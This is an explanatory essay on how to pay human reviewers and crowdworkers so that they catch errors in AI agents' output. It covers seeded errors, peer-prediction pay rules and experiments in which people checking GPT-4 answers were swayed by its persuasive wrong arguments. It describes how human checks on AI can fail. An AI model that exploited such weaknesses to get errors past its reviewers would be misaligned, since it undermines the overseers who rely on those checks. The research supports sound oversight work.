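*Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona, 2009) varied both how often a target appeared and what people gained by finding it or lost by missing it. People found a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards raised the detection rate again. A model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted their behaviour accurately. If this held for people checking AI agents, an employer could choose a detection rate and work out the reward needed to produce it.

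Other experiments contradict this, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found only a partial effect. Participants searched 400 displays, half of which contained one of three targets. The most common target appeared 140 times and earned one point, while the rarest appeared 20 times and earned seven, so each was worth 140 points over the session. Points bought entries in a £25 lottery.

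People missed the rare target more often than the common one and took longer to find it, although people guided purely by expected reward would have found both equally well. The gap between the targets was smaller than in a separate experiment where every target earned two points, so the unequal rewards seemed to help. However, that comparison was not planned, and each experiment had only 36 people, who had to answer within a second to earn anything.

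A reward seven times as large did not fully make up for a target being seven times as rare. If reviewers of AI work behave the same way, the formulas above give bonuses that are too small.

### What seeded targets changed

Seeding can help even when people aren't paid for finding targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students taking part for course credit to find a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one part of the session, some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones. The extra displays always contained a T, and the students saw where it was after answering. With the extra displays, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms remained very rare.

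However, the benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the seeded displays contained the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the seeded displays, which may explain the narrow benefit. They did not inspect more of the display.

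The fourth experiment removed the feedback for some students. Seeding still helped them find the letter that made up 80% of the seeded targets, but not the letter that made up 20%. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making a particular target seem more common. A bonus for catching seeded errors would add to this effect, but they did not test one.

Experiments with more realistic images have found similar results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one where a water bottle appeared in 44% of X-ray images and a gun in 1%. The frequent bottles did not help people find the gun. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of images, half of which contained a target. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. Two later studies, one with baggage screeners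 and one with specialists who check cell samples for cancer, found that such bursts improved sensitivity as well.

Chen and Howe tested whether seeding could replace a second reader in simulated breast screening. In the usual arrangement, two people examined every image independently and a third settled any disagreement. With seeding, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In a version with letters instead of tumours, people searched for about 23 seconds with seeding before deciding that nothing was there, compared with 14 seconds in the usual arrangement.

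With more realistic images, people found more targets than in the usual arrangement but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But they compared seeding with a second reader rather than with a single reader who saw no seeded images, so their result is less discouraging for an employer who has only one reviewer per item. They could also have missed a modest improvement, because only about 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment.

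Airports have used seeding for years. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The screeners' main incentive is to avoid a bad record, since those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take extra training.

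Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said the work had become more engaging. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the seeded images, because the airports may have differed in other ways and the authorities keep performance data secret.

### Could an employer seed errors in an agent's work?

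A projected gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a payment planted to test a reviewer could leave the bank if the reviewer approved it. The approval system would therefore have to block every planted action, even those the reviewer approved, and a fault in that system could do more damage than the errors it was meant to catch. A safer method is to replay recorded tasks in a copy of the software that has no access to real accounts.

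Errors planted in plans need extra care because they carry over into later steps. If the employer changes a return flight to Wednesday as a test, they should tell the reviewer straight after the reviewer approves the plan. Otherwise, the reviewer might book a hotel or move a meeting to fit a flight that does not exist.

Seeding errors, whether by replaying old cases or adding deliberate mistakes, is more practical for paid reviewers with a queue of similar items than for people checking their own agents. An employee who approves invoices from hundreds of suppliers may not notice that one comes from an old case. A traveller checking their own agent's work would immediately recognise someone else's trip, and probably wouldn't want deliberate mistakes in their own.

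The seeded errors also have to look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes or altering correct answers. If an alteration is too small, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept the answer, and if it is too large, the error may be obvious. Past mistakes are realistic, but a detail such as an old date can still reveal that they were seeded. In the model, a reviewer who can recognise every seeded item without checking it has no reason to check the others. Projected threats at airports sometimes look unrealistic too.

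Past mistakes become less useful as agents improve, because a reliable agent makes few new ones and a new version may fail in different ways from the old. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who often see seeded errors in dates would learn to check dates first, and might be no better at noticing a duplicate booking. An employer could seed many kinds of error, but with ten kinds at an overall rate of 5%, each would appear in only 0.5% of items. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might make people better at finding weapons in general, though nobody has yet shown this. Their study also used letters, and looking at letters is very different from comparing a booking with a request.

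Employers could tell reviewers about the scheme, as long as they hide which items are seeded. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists, and Yin and colleagues assume in their model that reviewers know both the seeding rate and the bonus.

A bonus for seeded errors can still encourage false alarms if reviewers only approve or reject. Someone who rejected all 1,000 actions would catch all 50 seeded errors and earn £62.50 without reading anything. The reviewers in the model can't earn the bonus this way because they have to supply the correct answer. When reviewers check an agent's actions, the employer could require them to supply a corrected action, or deduct money when they reject ordinary actions that turn out to be right.

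## How should crowdworkers who check AI output be paid?

AI companies hire crowdworkers through websites to rate and correct their models' answers, then use the results to train the next model or evaluate the current one. Researchers hire from the same kind of website, and most of the participants described so far came from one. An employer can pay workers for finding seeded errors because it knows where they are, but nobody has established the right answer for most of the AI output that crowdworkers judge. At Google DeepMind, trained fact-checkers had to judge every sentence before anyone could earn the accuracy bonus, and an employer who could afford that for every item would not need crowdworkers.

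### What higher pay bought before AI assistance

Mason and Watts (2009) paid a fixed sum per task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and let them do as many as they liked. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. That makes sense, because someone paid the same for every acceptable task gains more by starting another than by taking care over the current one.

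Early studies of paying for quality gave mixed results. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial and social schemes on a task analysing written material. Most had little effect, but combining money with a request to think about how other workers would answer improved accuracy. Yin, Chen and Sun offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents per task, on top of a one-cent base payment, for clicking buttons quickly or finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus affected neither the quality of the work nor the time people spent on it.

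The size of the bonus did matter when the same person saw two different bonuses. Everyone did two tasks, and for some the bonus changed in between. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, people's scores on the second pair of pictures dropped by about 0.8 of a difference, compared with the scores of people whose bonus stayed at 32 cents. A similar contrast between bonuses may have added to the effect of pay in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

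*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) explains much of this disagreement. The researchers paid 1,000 workers a base of $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more typos than workers without a bonus. Paying the extra $1 unconditionally worked about as well, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

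That second result seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that flat pay on Mechanical Turk still depends on performance, because an employer can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the fee and has a worse record. When they guaranteed the fee to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Higher pay may therefore have raised quality because workers had more to lose if their work was rejected.

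In a further experiment, a bonus of five cents did not help, while bonuses of $0.50 and $1 helped by similar amounts. Shaw and colleagues had offered only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. The smallest bonus that Yin, Chen and Sun offered was four times the base payment, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison. The score required to earn the bonus mattered less than the amount, unless the required score was very high. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found gave similar gains, but requiring all of them gave no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. The prize for the top 10% in the experiment by Beck and colleagues may have had the same problem.

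Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 typos per extra minute | More typos found |
| Comparing pairs of images | Yes, by 0.17 correct pairs per extra minute | More correct pairs |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear relation | No clear gain |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear relation | No clear gain |

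Workers copied 95% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75% of the speech correctly, but listening for longer apparently didn't help them make out the words.

The researchers recommend a pilot at flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better work. In the emissions task, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy and the prize made no difference, which fits the pattern. But the evidence covers only four tasks, and slow workers may just be careful people, in which case paying others to slow down would help less than the pilot suggests. The pilot is still cheap, and an employer could run it on recorded agent runs with known errors before offering bonuses.

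### Test questions with known answers

Employers usually pay for quality without checking everything by mixing in a few items whose answers they know and basing the bonus on those. Ho and colleagues did this in their handwriting task, where workers transcribed two images, knowing that the bonus depended on one of them but not which one. Seeded errors are test questions of this kind, though other test questions need not contain an error.

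That difference matters once workers can see an AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of items, the employer picks ten typical items as the test, and the bonus requires at least eight correct answers. A worker who always copies the AI will win the bonus in 93% of batches. If a persuasive mistake by the AI fools every worker, hardly any of them will lose pay.

The employer can instead choose test items on which the AI was wrong. But someone must already have found those errors, so the test will contain few of the mistakes that are hardest to see. If the expert who wrote the answer key also believed the AI, the key will list a mistake as correct, and a worker who catches it will lose money.

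Workers can also share test questions with each other. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Wortman Vaughan, 2016) describes a project that mapped contacts among 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers. About 13% were in touch with at least one other worker, mostly through online forums where people discuss tasks and employers. An employer who reuses the same test questions for months should expect some workers to recognise them.

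### Agreement with other workers

When nobody knows the correct answer, the employer can give several people the same item and pay those who agree. Ho and colleagues did this for proofreading, basing the bonus on the typos that other workers had found. This suited the task because a word that several people independently report as misspelt almost certainly is. Shaw and colleagues also report a clear improvement from deducting money for disagreement, but not from the other three performance payments they tried.

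Agreement between workers is a poor basis for pay when errors are uncommon, because it can reward workers for not reporting errors they think they have found. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong, and each worker independently flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. One worker will flag 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. A second worker will flag 64 of those 80 and 9 of those 90, or 73 of the 170. A worker who thinks they have found an error therefore has only a 43% chance that the other worker will flag it too, so they earn more under agreement pay by not flagging it.

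A persuasive AI makes this worse because it gives all the workers the same answer to agree on. If all but one of them accept a wrong answer, they collect the bonus for agreeing, and the worker who found the mistake does not. This can happen even when the workers are diligent and never talk to each other, because the same argument can convince them all.

Deliberate copying may be less common than one would expect from the incentives. Wortman Vaughan describes an experiment by Suri and colleagues in which 175 workers rolled a die in private and earned $0.25 for each point they reported. The average report was 3.9, compared with about 3.5 if everyone had been honest, so some workers cheated but most did not claim as much as they could. However, honest workers can still believe a wrong answer.

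### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

Economists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that can make it profitable for workers to report honestly even when their honest report is likely to be in the minority. The employer treats each worker's report as a forecast of what another worker will say, and pays more when the forecast is more accurate.

The same 1,000 answers can serve as an example. If a worker flags an answer, the chance that a second careful worker flags it too is 43%. If the first worker accepts it, the chance is 97 in 830, or about 12%. The employer uses these two figures as the forecasts and pays

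10p × [1 − (result − forecast)²],

where the result is 1 if the second worker flags the answer and 0 if not. This is a version of the Brier score, a formula that originated in the grading of weather forecasts. It gives the following payments.

| | The other worker flags | The other worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| You flag | 6.7p | 8.2p |
| You accept | 2.2p | 9.9p |

A worker who sees an apparent error can expect about 7.5p for flagging it and 6.6p for accepting the output. A worker who sees nothing wrong can expect 9.0p for accepting and 8.0p for flagging. Both can expect to earn more by reporting honestly, even though a worker who flags an error will probably disagree with the other worker.

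The employer has to know roughly how common errors are and how well people detect them, or the forecasts will be off. The more serious condition is that the other workers really check. If they all accept the AI's answer, a worker earns 9.9p for accepting it too and 8.2p for flagging it, so a worker who catches an error and reports it loses 1.7p. Workers also earn more when everybody accepts without checking than when everybody checks and reports honestly, which pays an average of only about 8.7p each.

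A refinement is to pay two workers only for how much more often they agree on the same item than on unrelated items. Workers who mark everything "correct" then earn nothing, because they agree just as often on unrelated items. But when the AI's answers vary, workers can still earn more by copying it than by judging for themselves. Suppose the AI sorts posts into two equally common categories. Two workers who copy it agree on every post and on half of the unrelated pairs, a margin of 50 percentage points. Two workers who judge independently, and are each right 80% of the time, agree on 68% of the posts and also half of the unrelated pairs, a margin of 18 points.

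It would be safer to compare each worker who sees the AI's answer with one who does not. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the unaided worker 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A worker who copies the AI then matches the unaided worker on 74% of items, and one who corrects half of the AI's errors matches on 77%. A bonus for each match therefore rewards catching errors, but if the bonus is 10p, correcting half of the AI's errors earns a worker an average of only 0.3p more per item.

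### Pay for work that later proves useful

Another option is to pay a bonus if the work turns out to improve something. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

In their first experiment, 192 Prolific workers each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. For each person, the chatbot's own answer was right on three of the four questions. (The paper names GPT-3.5 as the chatbot in one place and GPT-4 in another.)

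Afterwards, the researchers gave each worker's conversations to GPT-3.5, told it to imitate the worker's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 similar questions. Without the conversations, it got 75% right. A worker whose method raised this score by at least ten percentage points would earn a £6 bonus on top of the £18.16 that everyone received. All the workers were eligible, but only half of them, chosen at random, knew about the bonus.

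Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence. With about 380 answers in each half, the experiment could have missed a difference of around six points. Nobody earned the bonus, which required 85%, although one worker's method brought the AI to 84.9%.

People had little idea how to earn the bonus they were offered. They could try harder to answer the questions, but the bonus depended on whether a machine could learn something from their conversations, which they couldn't tell while working. Proofreaders, by contrast, can expect to find more typos if they reread a page.

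The workers also did slightly worse than if they had accepted every chatbot answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, while the chatbot's was 75%. In the 192 cases where the chatbot's answer was wrong, the workers ended up with the right answer 72 times (38%), and in 20 of those the chatbot's replies to their questioning had supported the right answer. The published averages imply that they also failed to accept about 18% of the chatbot's right answers.

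Paying for usefulness still requires known answers. Recchia and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had an answer key for the 72 questions. A company without an answer key would have to ask other people whether the retrained AI had improved. If those people find the same mistakes convincing, a worker could earn the bonus for labels that taught the AI a persuasive mistake.

### What happened when everyone saw the same argument

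The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues came close to the situation in which these payment rules fail. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers all saw the same answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. Half of them also had a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

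GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if it had accepted every GPT-4 answer, even though each spent more than 700 hours on research. Ten other people who worked without any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the first two groups.

Searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confidence grew whenever someone found support for any part of the argument. That could easily have happened with one of their Lojban questions, where people had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the opening words and listed them as something to check, but both possible answers began with those words. Someone who looked them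 up would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly, but would learn nothing about which answer was right.

Higher confidence doesn't always indicate bias, because the AI was usually right and finding support for its argument is some evidence that the argument is right. But if the research had worked as intended, confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen.

The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question regardless of their answers. Partway through the study, the researchers added a bonus, and the remaining 39 people could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Accuracy was 74% to 75% in the second group, compared with 72% to 74% in the first. This is weak evidence about the bonus, because the researchers did not assign people to the two pay schemes at random and changed the instructions at the same time. However, confidence in wrong answers also rose in the second group, which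 shows that a large payment for accuracy was not enough to prevent that rise.

Someone who copied GPT-4 would earn an average of $11.25 of the $15, so at most $3.75 per question paid for finding its mistakes. The second group was allowed to research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

The material workers read seemed to matter more than the money they could earn. In the first experiment, half of the workers began by reading two arguments from the AI, one for each answer. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, though not overall, and the researchers had not planned that comparison. The list of points to look up gave no such benefit, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

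### What researchers pay, and what they report

Most studies of people working with AI make it hard for readers to judge whether pay affected the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help, using a search that ended in November 2023. Of these, 83 report a base payment, 52 report a bonus, and eight do not mention pay. Forty-seven report both, which leaves 36 that report only base pay (the review gives 41, which does not fit its other totals).

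Researchers rarely explain how they chose the amounts they paid. Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how the incentives may have affected the findings, and five discuss how the researchers explained the pay to participants. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid the bonus to everyone. When a paper reports that people accepted many wrong answers, readers often can't tell whether those people had anything to gain by checking more carefully.

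Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers plan pay in five steps:

1. Decide which behaviour the payment should encourage.
2. Set a fair base rate, using the minimum wage, the website's recommendations and a pilot study.
3. Decide whether to add a bonus, how large it should be, and how to measure what earns it.
4. Ask participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results, and report it.

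The review also provides a template for describing pay in a paper and a public collection of past pay schemes. These practices are sensible, but the review does not test whether studies that follow them produce better data. Its two worked examples only suggest changes to finished studies.

In a trip-planning study, Kaur and colleagues paid participants £8 an hour plus £0.20 for each accurate response. They considered paying more for correct answers on items where the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from accepting its advice blindly. They decided against it because they wanted to measure how far people rely on AI of their own accord, and the bonus would have changed that. An employer who wants errors caught would welcome the change, but can only pay such a bonus on items where someone already knows that the AI is wrong.
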